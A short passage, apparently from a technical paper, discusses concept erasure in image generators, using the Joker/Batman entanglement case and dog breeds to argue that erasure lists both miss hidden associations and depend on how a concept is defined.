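Lists also leave the connections inside the generator in place. When Xue and colleagues erased the Joker, the coreference "Gotham City antagonist" also removed Batman, because the generator strongly associates Gotham City with him. The phrase fairly describes the Joker, so including it was not obviously wrong. Dropping it would protect Batman but might leave a way to request the Joker. Keeping it and adding Batman to the retained concepts would make two terms of the loss conflict. The entanglement view predicts cases like this, which a clearer definition of the Joker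 would not resolve.

For dog breeds, by contrast, the main problem is defining the concept. The right definition depends on the purpose of the erasure, which a language model can't infer from the word "dog" alone. CRCE lets an expert revise the lists in further rounds of conversation, so a person can at least make the decision. With MapRoute's default list, a developer who asked to erase airplanes could also erase helicopters without choosing to.
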